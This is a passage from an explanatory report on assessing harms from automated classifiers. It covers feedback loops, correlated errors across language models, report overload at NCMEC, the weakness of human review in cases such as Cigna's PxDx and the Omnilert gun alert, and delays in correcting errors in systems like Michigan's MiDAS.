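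The danger is that a woman with a low score has a cancer that the second reader would have caught. Such cancers often show up later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the number of interval cancers in a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the usual two readers and followed them for two years.

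| | With AI | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that they would accept AI if it increased the rate of interval cancers by less than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI met the researchers' standard, but the trial doesn't establish that it reduces interval cancers. If the true effect were an 18% increase, AI would lead to about one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened.

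The improvement in sensitivity is statistically clearer, but it slightly overstates the benefit. The percentages imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it. Most of the improvement comes from those 76 additional cancers, some of which might never have made anyone ill, and little comes from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Interval cancers are a better measure of the harm of a missed case because, by definition, they were diagnosed later. The AI group also had fewer large and invasive interval cancers, though this difference is reported only descriptively.

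At least one radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so a low score removed only the second opinion. The result doesn't carry over to a system in which nobody looks at low-risk cases. It also reflects the combined effect of two uses of AI, since the software that replaced the second reader also helped the first.

Spain could run a similar trial of VioGén without giving any woman less protection than she gets now. The police would choose some women rated low risk at random, follow them up as if they were at medium risk, and compare the share in each group who were attacked again. If the extra attention reduced that share from 14% to 12%, about 4,400 women in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a halving of killings would take more than 150,000 women in each group, more than all the active cases in the country.

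## Checking for feedback, shared errors and overloaded recipients

The calculations so far treated each error as a separate event, so twice as many cases meant twice as many wrong labels. Harm can grow faster than the number of cases. A label can distort the data used to train the next model, a second check can miss the same people as the first, and a team that gets too many flags may stop acting on the correct ones.

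### How labels steer the search

Suppose a benefits office covers two districts, and 10% of the claims in each are fraudulent. By chance, past checks found 12 frauds in the north and 8 in the south. A model trained on these results assigns 60 of the next 100 checks to the north. Inspectors find six frauds there and four in the south, as expected at a 10% rate. The totals are now 18 and 12, so the north still accounts for 60% of recorded fraud and gets 60% of the checks again. More data never correct the mistake, and the model continues to predict accurately where inspectors will find fraud.

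*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves that something similar happens when software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. Officers discover crimes only where the software sends them. The proof models the records as an urn containing a red ball for each recorded crime in one area and a black ball for each in another. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn at random determines which area the officer visits, and if the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. With equal crime rates, the share of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the starting records. With unequal rates, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol, even if the rates are 10% and 11%.

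This drift can take a very long time. If chance is ignored, two areas with those rates that start with ten recorded crimes each would reach a 60:40 split after about 1,400 discoveries, but a 90:10 split would take hundreds of billions. The drift is faster when the rates differ more or when the software stops using old records sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, whose estimated drug use justified a patrol split of about 57:43. They removed about 1% of the urn's balls each day to imitate software that stops using old records. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model converged on sending every patrol to the first area.

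The distortion was much smaller when the urn also counted crimes that residents reported, with equal weight. By the paper's formula, the first area would then get about 60% of the patrols instead of 57%. A steady supply of data that the labels didn't select can therefore prevent most of the damage, but PredPol, a commercial policing program, still seemed prone to runaway feedback in simulations with many reported crimes.

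The researchers' remedy is to ignore discoveries in proportion to how often police visit. If 90% of patrols go to one of two areas, the operator ignores 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other. If there are 1,000 patrols and each has a 10% chance of discovering a crime, the areas produce about 90 and 10 discoveries, and the operator keeps about 9 from each. In simulations, this brought both the urn and PredPol close to the right split. But the remedy relies on police discovering crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it might fail otherwise.

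### Predictions that change the outcome

In the urn example, the amount of crime stayed the same and only the records changed. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome itself. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call this performative prediction in their 2020 paper of the same name. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

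A version of the paper's simplest example shows how such a loop can settle. Suppose 70% of a group of applicants would default if the bank's prediction had no effect, and the true default rate rises by one point for every ten points the prediction is above 50%. The first model predicts 70%, the bank sets its interest rates accordingly, and 72% default. The retrained model predicts 72%, which raises the true rate to 72.2%. The rate then barely moves, because each change is a tenth the size of the one before.

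The general rule concerns a model with parameters θ and the data D(θ) that result from using it. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on D(θ) gives the same model again. Three numbers determine whether repeated retraining is sure to get there:

- ε is the most that the data can move for a given change in the parameters.
- β is the most that the slope of the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) can change for a given change in the parameters or the data.
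- γ is the least curvature the loss has, so a high γ means the loss has a sharply defined minimum.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below one, so the models move closer together every round and retraining settles on a single stable model. If ε is larger, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, a prediction below one half makes the outcome 1 and any other prediction makes it 0, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

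*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops these conditions. It proves a form of stability for algorithms that keep updating and, over time, do nearly as well as the best fixed model would have done.

A stable loop can still cause harm. The bank's final model looks perfect in an accuracy test because it predicts a 72.2% default rate and 72.2% default, but the prediction itself causes more than two of those percentage points. In this example, choosing the model with the smallest error would make the harm slightly worse. That model predicts 75%, which raises the true rate to 72.5%, and its error is smaller because a more lopsided outcome is easier to predict.

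Assessors can rarely calculate ε, but they can use random checks to test whether feedback from the labels is distorting the search. The operator sends perhaps one check in twenty to a randomly chosen case and records the reason for every check. The assessor then compares the number of frauds found per random check. In the two districts above, that rate would be 10% in both, whereas the total number of frauds found would still be higher in the north.

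To find out whether labels change outcomes, the operator ignores the label for a random sample and compares the results with those of cases where the label was followed. The bank could offer some "high risk" applicants its standard interest rate and see how many default. Where ignoring a label might endanger somebody, the operator can give people more help than their label calls for, but not less, as in the trial suggested earlier for women whom VioGén rates low risk.

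### Checks that miss the same cases

Operators often add a second check to catch what the first one misses. Suppose each check misses 5% of 10,000 dangerous cases, or 500. If their errors are independent, the second check misses 5% of the 500 that got past the first, which leaves 25 cases, or 0.25% of the total. If both checks miss the same 500 cases, the miss rate stays at 5%, and the second check adds only expense and false reassurance.

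Language models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company. More accurate models may therefore be worse at catching each other's mistakes.

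*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Weak models outvoting the best one may explain part of that gap. But if the models' errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would be right about 95% of the time.

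These percentages don't carry over directly to a classifier with two labels, because it can be wrong about a case in only one way. The relevant figure there is how often both checks are wrong about the same case. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong, and an assessor can adapt this measure. For two checks that each miss 5% of dangerous cases, the result would be about 2.6% if their errors were independent and 100% if they were identical.

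To test whether two checks share errors, the assessor needs cases whose true answers are known, and should test missed cases and wrong flags separately. If each check misses 5% of dangerous cases, the first will miss about 50 out of 1,000. The assessor then runs the second check on those 50. If it misses two or three, the checks are close to independent. If it misses 30, the two checks together miss 3% of dangerous cases, when independent checks would miss about 0.25%.

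People have to establish the true answers, because another model may make the same errors as the one being assessed. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it made the same mistake. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies that used language models to judge medical text. Thirteen involved no human expert, and 27 relied only on judges from OpenAI's GPT family. High agreement between such a judge and the system it evaluates could mean that both are right or that both lack the same knowledge.

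Extra checks help when the checkers notice different things. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) examined peer review at two AI conferences and found that a single human reviewer covered about 5 of 23 kinds of issue, while all of a paper's reviewers together covered about 9. These figures count the topics reviewers raised and don't measure whether the comments were right.

### People rejected by every system

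When different institutions share errors, a wrong decision can be harder to escape. A person wrongly rejected by one employer can apply to another, but this helps much less if both use the same model. Researchers call the reliance of many decision-makers on the same or similar models algorithmic monoculture.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview from any firm. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none, because every firm would choose the same quarter. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not every rejection was a mistake.

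The same study found that sharing a model had some advantages for applicants. In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person and each applicant could take only one job, so the number of people hired hardly depended on the models. When every firm used the same model, successful applicants got jobs they liked better because they had more offers to choose from. People who could apply to only a few firms were also at less of a disadvantage. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to be hired when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

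This is a good reason not to assume that monoculture always hurts applicants as a group. But the measure of how much people liked their jobs leaves out everyone who didn't get one. The benefit also depends on a fixed number of vacancies, where rejecting one person leaves a place for another. When several banks wrongly close someone's accounts, nobody else gains one. For labels that can lead to closed accounts or stopped benefits, the assessor should ask which other institutions use the same model or supplier and, if those institutions agree, run a sample of wrongly flagged cases through their systems. If most of these cases are flagged by every system, the people affected have no real alternative.

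### Too many reports to investigate

A recipient can also have too many flags to investigate. Suppose a police team can investigate 1,000 reports a month and receives 1,000, of which 100 are true, so it investigates all 100 true reports. The sender then lowers its classifier's threshold and sends 10,000 reports, of which 150 are true. If the team can't tell which reports are true, it investigates 1,000 roughly at random and reaches about 15 true ones, 85% fewer than before, even though the classifier caught 50% more.

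US law requires online platforms to report suspected child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline and passes reports to the police. It received Google's report about the father's photographs for a doctor. Slow handling can be very dangerous because some reports concern children at imminent risk. NCMEC told Congress that it gets more than 1,400 such reports a day.

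The law doesn't specify what a report must contain. According to a letter from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee (Grassley, 2026), about 10% of the reports in 2024 contained too little information for NCMEC to tell where the offence happened or which police force should handle it.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the largest sender. In February 2026, NCMEC's Fallon McNulty told the jury in New Mexico's lawsuit against the company that Meta had repeatedly sent the same viral memes (Hughes, 2026, *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms*). She said other reports concerned hacked accounts but named only the original owners, which led the police to dead ends. About two-thirds of the country's specialist police units had at one time declined Meta's tips because of their poor quality. McNulty added that reporting had improved over the previous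 two years or so. New Mexico officials also testified that many of the tips were "trash" (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*).

### False reports and thin ones

In April 2026, Grassley published NCMEC's figures on eight companies that together sent over 17 million reports in 2025, or 81% of the total. The table's figures come from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), except for Amazon's share of false reports, which the company established later.

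| Company | Reports in 2025 | Problem | False or thin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly 11 million | Quality problems in nearly 1.2 million reports on enticement and trafficking; errors by a classifier that estimates age; duplicates | Both |
| TikTok | Over 3.6 million | Routinely included material unrelated to child exploitation | False |
| Amazon AI Services | Over 1.1 million | No location or suspect in any report; 99.6% wrong | Both |
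| Snapchat | Over 752,000 | Police couldn't use over 80% of the reports on which they gave feedback | Mostly thin |
| X.AI | Over 135,000 | Over 90% at first had too little information about the user | Thin |
| Grindr | Over 111,000 | Only 4% gave any location | Thin |

A false report describes something that isn't child exploitation, while a thin report may describe a real crime but lacks the details investigators need. Both kinds waste investigators' time, but they need different remedies. X.AI fixed its thin reports by resending them with more information about the users, but adding such details to a false report would only help the police find an innocent person.

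When reports contain too little information, the recipient can't always tell that they are false, as happened with Amazon's. In April, NCMEC knew only that it couldn't act on any of Amazon's reports. Amazon later had people review them and confirmed only 4,376 as abuse material, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). The company retracted the false reports and now has people review what its system finds on the public web before reporting it.

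Companies have a reason to send too many reports. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended their reporting duty to cover the enticement and trafficking of children, and raised the fines for failing to report. A company that omits a true report risks a fine, while a false report mostly burdens the police and the accused person. Under the cost-based threshold rule, a company that considers only its own costs will therefore set a very low threshold. At the New Mexico trial, Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, blamed federal reporting law for the excess reports.

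In its May reply to Grassley, Meta (2026) agreed that its reports on enticement had surged since 2024, partly because of the Act, and that the surge had made it harder for investigators to set priorities. Meta also uses a classifier to look for minors who claim to be adults. It said its reports hadn't explained why it thought a user was a child, so investigators couldn't persuade judges to let them request the user's records. Meta has since included more of the conversation in its reports, and it adds a note when the classifier is the only evidence that the user is a minor.

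Meta also blamed NCMEC for part of the overload. In September 2025 the two organisations had introduced a category for less urgent reports, which NCMEC was supposed to pass on for information only. Meta says an error in NCMEC's software sent these reports straight to investigators until January 2026. It also says that fixing the error cut the number of reports reaching investigators by about 45%, not counting reports about abuse images. If that figure, which comes only from Meta, is right, a large part of the load came from a routing mistake that no test of Meta's classifiers could have found.

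By August 2026, NCMEC reported that all eight companies had significantly improved their reporting. Grassley credits the inquiry, which probably helped, but Meta says it made several of its changes in 2025, before the inquiry began.

The number of reports can't measure this improvement. Souras of NCMEC told Congress that the total fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024 after it let platforms bundle reports about the same viral material. Bundling saves investigators work, but each bundle still contains every user and incident, so the fall doesn't mean that abuse declined or that the classifiers made fewer mistakes.

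The assessor tests for overload by asking the recipient how many reports it can investigate in a week and comparing this with the number it expects from all senders. The assessor then gives an investigator 100 recent reports exactly as they arrived. The investigator says whether each one is usable and, if not, which fact is missing. Someone at the operator who can see the original material checks the same 100 for false reports, since the investigator may not be able to recognise a false report that also has little detail.

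If the recipient can't keep up, the operator can raise the threshold, merge duplicates or have people check flags before sending them. An operator with a legal duty to report may not be allowed to hold flags back, but it can still mark the urgent ones. The assessor should then count how many true cases the recipient investigates, because that number can fall even as the operator sends more flags.

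## Testing whether human review stops errors

Operators often defend a classifier by saying that a person checks its labels. A reviewer who stops a wrong label also stops everything that would have followed from it, so review can be a real limit on harm. Its strength depends on how many wrong labels reviewers actually stop. DOGE staff handled every humanities grant by hand, yet the government couldn't point to a single "Yes" from ChatGPT that they had overruled. (Having a reviewer doesn't exempt a system from regulation either, as the legal step explains.)

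### What review needs

Review has to come before the action. If a payment stops on Monday and a caseworker reads the file on Thursday, the review shortens the harm but doesn't prevent it. The reviewer also needs information that didn't come from the classifier, such as the original application, and time to read it, because someone who sees only a label and a score can do little except agree. The reviewer must also be able to overrule the label without missing a target, doing extra paperwork or getting a bad appraisal.

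| Condition | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Review comes first | Compare the times of the label, the review and each recipient's action | An action starts before the review ends |
| Independent information | Have reviewers decide 50 cases with the label hidden | They can't decide without it |
| Enough time | Divide the reviewers' working hours by the number of flags | The result is shorter than a careful review |
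| Authority | Follow twenty overruled labels to the end | The action went ahead anyway |
| No penalty | Compare the workload and appraisals of reviewers who overrule often with those of reviewers who rarely do | Overruling costs time or lowers ratings |

Reviewers can miss most errors even when a system passes all five tests, so the assessor should also measure how many errors they catch.

### Planting known errors

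The assessor collects closed cases for which people have established the true answer, changes the identifying details and adds the cases to the reviewers' normal queue. The cases should include both wrong and correct flags, because a reviewer who rejected every flag would catch every planted error. Reviewers should know that such tests happen but not which cases are tests. The software must block any real action on a planted case.

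In the earlier example, the benefits office's classifier produces 27,800 flags, 19,800 of them wrong. If its reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted wrong flags, about 7,900 eligible claimants would still face the consequences of a wrong flag. With only 100 planted cases, the true catch rate could easily be from 50% to 69%, so the number could be between about 6,100 and 9,900. Even if the reviewers caught all 100, they might still miss up to 3% of wrong flags, or about 600 people.

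An easier check uses existing records. Since 71% of this office's flags are wrong, good reviewers should overrule about 71% of them. If they overrule only 5%, at least 18,400 wrong flags get through, even if every decision to overrule is correct.

Neither test covers missed cases, so the assessor should count review as limiting them only if reviewers also see a sample of unflagged claims.

### How many hours review takes

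At 30 minutes each, checking 27,800 flags takes 13,900 hours. If a reviewer has 1,500 hours a year for casework, the office needs between nine and ten full-time reviewers. With four, it could check 12,000 flags properly and leave 15,800 unchecked, or check all 27,800 for 13 minutes each. Halving the false positive rate would save 4,950 hours, more than three reviewers' work for a year.

A yearly average can make a review workload look manageable even if reviewers could not keep up in the busiest weeks. HMRC opened 5,240 Child Benefit enquiries in its busiest week. A 30-minute check before each one would have required about 87 people to spend 30 hours each that week on checks alone.

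The operator should decide in advance whether payments continue while a flag awaits review. Stopping them leaves eligible claimants without income for as long as the office is short of staff, while continuing them means that a backlog costs the office money.

### What people do with algorithmic advice

Researchers have found two opposite faults in people who use algorithmic advice to make decisions. People with automation bias follow the advice even when information they have contradicts it. People with algorithm aversion disregard the advice even when it would improve their decisions, often after seeing the algorithm fail. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews this research. Most studies of automation bias concern tasks such as flying a plane or diagnosing a patient, where people could in principle know the right answer, while studies of aversion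 mostly concern forecasts, such as whether a defendant will appear in court. Complex tasks and time pressure can increase overreliance, and making people accountable to others for their decisions can reduce it.

A tool can have little effect if reviewers are averse to using it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large 2009 pilot in which researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it. Reviewers who ignore a tool this often would stop most of its errors, but they would also lose most of its benefits.

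People may also notice errors in one direction more than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations containing human mistakes. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but discounted those that were mistakenly high. An assessor who plants errors in only one direction could therefore badly misjudge the reviewers.

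### An accidental test in Allegheny County

In their own study, De-Arteaga and colleagues found more encouraging evidence about human review. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether to investigate calls about possible child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20, using records on the family's welfare, criminal and health history. If the predicted risk that a child would be placed outside the home scored 18 or more, the call got the label "mandatory screen-in". A worker then needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

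A software fault made the tool read some of these records as zero, so it sometimes displayed the wrong score. Most errors were small. In a study of 11,802 calls, the researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. The fault had in effect introduced errors into real work, and an ethics board would be unlikely to allow researchers to do that deliberately in cases involving children at risk.

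The workers corrected for many scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case in more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low and in 15% of the others, so the workers seem to have chosen the extra investigations well. The workers investigated calls that deserved the mandatory label about equally often whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

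Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 43% of the calls wrongly displayed as mandatory, but also 34% of all calls displayed as mandatory, so much of that 43% may reflect a general willingness to disagree. Some of the wrongly labelled calls presumably had a correct score just below 18 and deserved an investigation anyway. Below the highest scores, workers showed little sign of noticing overestimates. They may have worried more about leaving a child in danger than about investigating a family unnecessarily, in which case they were applying their own version of the cost-based threshold.

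### Why these workers overruled the tool

De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't test what caused these results, but they suggest several reasons. The workers heard the calls themselves and could look up the family's records in a separate system, where the values the tool read as zero were still correct. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so workers hired later might depend on it more.

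The tool showed only a number, without reasons. The researchers think an explanation might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged workers from checking the original records.

Limited resources may also have helped. The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it had no capacity for more. Workers who have to turn down more than half of all calls have a practical reason to question a high score, while a reviewer whose employer saves money on every flag has an incentive to accept it.

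None of this shows that review would work as well elsewhere. The workers caught errors that were visible in records they could read. They would have had much more trouble with an error that appeared in both the tool's data and their own.

### Cigna's PxDx

ProPublica, a US news organisation, investigated the health insurer Cigna with The Capitol Forum and described a review that would fail most of these tests. Cigna's system, PxDx, checks the diagnosis on a claim against a list of those Cigna accepts for that test or treatment. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the system marks the claim for denial, and a company doctor has to sign off on the denial.

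Internal documents showed that in two months of 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor said signing 50 denials took about ten seconds, and former employees said doctors didn't see patient records. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had handled.

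Alan Muney, who led the team that created the system, defended it as a way to save money. Processing a denial individually can cost a few hundred dollars, as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had previously paid such claims without looking at them. Although a doctor who has approved the list once arguably has little to add to each match, the list makes no exception for an unusual patient. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed a man's vitamin D deficiency, and on appeal it objected that he had no previously documented deficiency. An outside doctor overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

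Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", though it admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. PxDx is a classifier whether or not it is an algorithm, as is HMRC's matching of travel records.

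In 2025 a federal judge in California let part of that lawsuit proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the surviving claims concern unfair competition and Cigna's duties to the people it covers, given its own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. The judge found that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The ruling didn't decide whether the doctors' review was adequate. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and the court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, according to *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (Morbey and Nicholson, 2026).

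### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The dispute over nH Predict is mostly about how much authority its forecasts had and whether employees were punished for departing from them. The program, owned by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth, forecasts, among other things, how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. Patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used these forecasts in place of doctors' judgement to end coverage, and that it disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from them, according to *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp and colleagues, 2026).

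The plaintiffs cite a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The program's effect on this rate can't be isolated, because UnitedHealth began using the program and naviHealth's reviewers on the same day, 1 July 2019. Care after a hospital stay also normally includes rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict. The plaintiffs also say that patients who appealed refusals of advance approval won more than 80% of the time. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all refusals could be much lower.

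UnitedHealth Group denies the central claim. It states in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that only doctors can deny coverage and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it, and they refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors. The coordinators use nH Predict's forecasts to plan patients' discharge and to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs the facility.

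Even if this account is right, the forecast can still affect when coverage ends. A patient with a short forecast may be reviewed earlier, and a doctor might end coverage at any review. To test this, an assessor could set review dates without using the forecast for a random sample of patients, then compare how long their coverage lasts with how long it lasts for other patients.

The judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had promised in its own documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota then required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, and on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff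 who make recommendations about care. An assessor would need the same records to find out whether reviewers are penalized for disagreeing with the tool. The court explicitly left open whether the company uses nH Predict to decide coverage.

In September the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the amendment concerns a "filed-rate" defence. It doesn't establish how the reviewers worked.

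### The cancelled gun alert

Reviewers can reach the right decision in time and still fail to stop the action. On 20 October 2025, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, ate a packet of crisps outside with friends after football practice. Minutes later, he told The Baltimore Banner, police officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the empty packet. He remembered wondering whether he was about to die, according to an interview quoted by ABC17 News.

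The school system uses Omnilert, a program that looks for guns in images from more than 7,000 cameras. Early reports said that reviewers had cancelled the alert before the police came. The official timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) confirms this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
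| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The principal didn't know that the reviewers had cancelled the alert, according to The Baltimore Banner. Omnilert sends alerts and cancellations to other administrators "for awareness purposes" while the safety staff review the alert. The cancellation blocked the official route to the police, but it didn't stop the principal from making a phone call eleven minutes later. Omnilert's monitoring team had also looked at the image and thought it appeared to show a firearm, so another human check had failed.

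Both the company and the school system said the technology had worked as intended. That may be true of the detector, which can't avoid every false positive, but the design let an unreviewed label reach people who could act on it. The school system promised to remind staff of the procedure during annual training and told administrators to contact a safety or schools director with any concerns. This should help, but it relies on people remembering the procedure when they think a student has a gun.

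The system could instead hold the wider notification until the reviewers decide. If the gun is real, the delay could lead to deaths. In this case, the review took about two minutes, and the safety staff could alert the police as soon as they confirmed a weapon. An assessor can test such a system by sending a practice alert, cancelling it and asking everyone who received it what they would do next. The police should know about the exercise beforehand.

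### The UK's test on Universal Credit

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing an AI model that helps select claims for review in Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department says staff will make all decisions. Four weeks before that report, the department told Parliament that it doesn't use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The two statements are compatible if the model selects a claim for a check and an employee then decides whether to refer it for investigation.

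The assessor first needs to establish which decisions staff make. A selected claimant has to find documents and answer questions, whatever the outcome. Nobody reviews the label before that burden begins if staff decide only the outcome and can't drop a selected claim before anyone contacts the claimant. Whether payments continue during the check also matters, as HMRC's suspensions showed.

Staff who examine the claimant's own evidence have independent information, which Cigna's doctors reportedly lacked. To judge whether staff have enough time, the assessor needs the number of selected claims and the hours available. The department plans to deploy up to 3,000 additional counter-fraud staff, but the assessor can't use that figure without knowing how many will work on these reviews and how many claims each will get.

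Penalties need particular attention, because the department has committed to saving £14.6 billion from its work on fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030–31. This national target would put pressure on individual reviewers if managers divided it into quotas for each team, or if closing a claim as correct took more paperwork than reducing it. The assessor should look at appraisal forms and measure how long each outcome takes to record.

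The department could measure the reviewers' independence without planting false cases. It would add randomly chosen claims to the queue and show reviewers the model's flag on only a random half of the claims the model had selected. If reviewers who see the flag find substantially more errors than those who don't, a second team should recheck both groups of claims without seeing the flag. This would show whether the flag made reviewers more thorough or made them treat correct claims as wrong.

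## Finding out how long errors last and whether they can be undone

The harm a classifier does depends on how many wrong labels it produces and how long they last. Suppose a benefits office wrongly suspends payments to 100 people a week, takes *D* weeks to notice, and needs another *R* weeks to restore all the payments. It suspends 100*D* people, who go without money for an average of *D*/2 + *R* weeks each. If *D* is 4 and *R* is 2, 400 people miss a total of 1,600 weekly payments. If the office takes a year to notice and *R* is still 2, 5,200 people miss 145,600 weekly payments. Halving the error rate would only halve either total, but making the detection delay 13 times as long makes the harm 91 times as great, because the delay adds new victims and also lengthens the wait of the earlier ones.

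### What a correction repairs

This calculation assumes that the harm is the same every week and stops when the operator withdraws the label, but often neither is true.

| What happens to the harm | Examples | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| It ends with the correction | A message in the wrong folder, an extra check | Withdraw the label |
| It needs active repair | Seized wages, a bad credit record, lost customers | Refund, compensate, and write to everyone who received the label |
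| Nothing can repair it | A death, deleted photographs, years apart from a child | Prevent it, since money can only acknowledge it |

A harm can move down this table over time. A family whose benefit stops for a day may not notice, but after ten weeks it may have borrowed to pay the rent, and after a year it may have lost its home. Backdated payments, such as those HMRC made, don't undo an eviction. For each action on the list, the assessor should therefore compare how long it stays reversible with how long a correction usually takes. If the operator deletes a banned user's files after 30 days and appeals take 60, a successful appeal comes too late to save the files.

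### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The state wanted it to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Government Technology reports that MiDAS decided many cases without human involvement until 7 August 2015, and that some of those cases dated back to 2007.

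MiDAS compared what people had told the agency with other records, such as employers' wage reports, and treated a mismatch as possible fraud. Many mismatches came from the way the agency calculated weekly earnings. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but eligibility depended on each week's earnings, so the agency spread the quarterly total evenly over the weeks. Someone who lost a job halfway through a quarter and then claimed benefits therefore appeared to have earned wages while claiming them.

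In its 2019 opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a lawsuit against agency officials and contractors, a federal appeals court summarised the claimants' account of the next step. MiDAS sent a questionnaire to the person's online account with the agency and allowed ten days for a reply. If the person didn't reply, MiDAS issued a finding of fraud. Many of these people had stopped claiming benefits long before and had no reason to log in.

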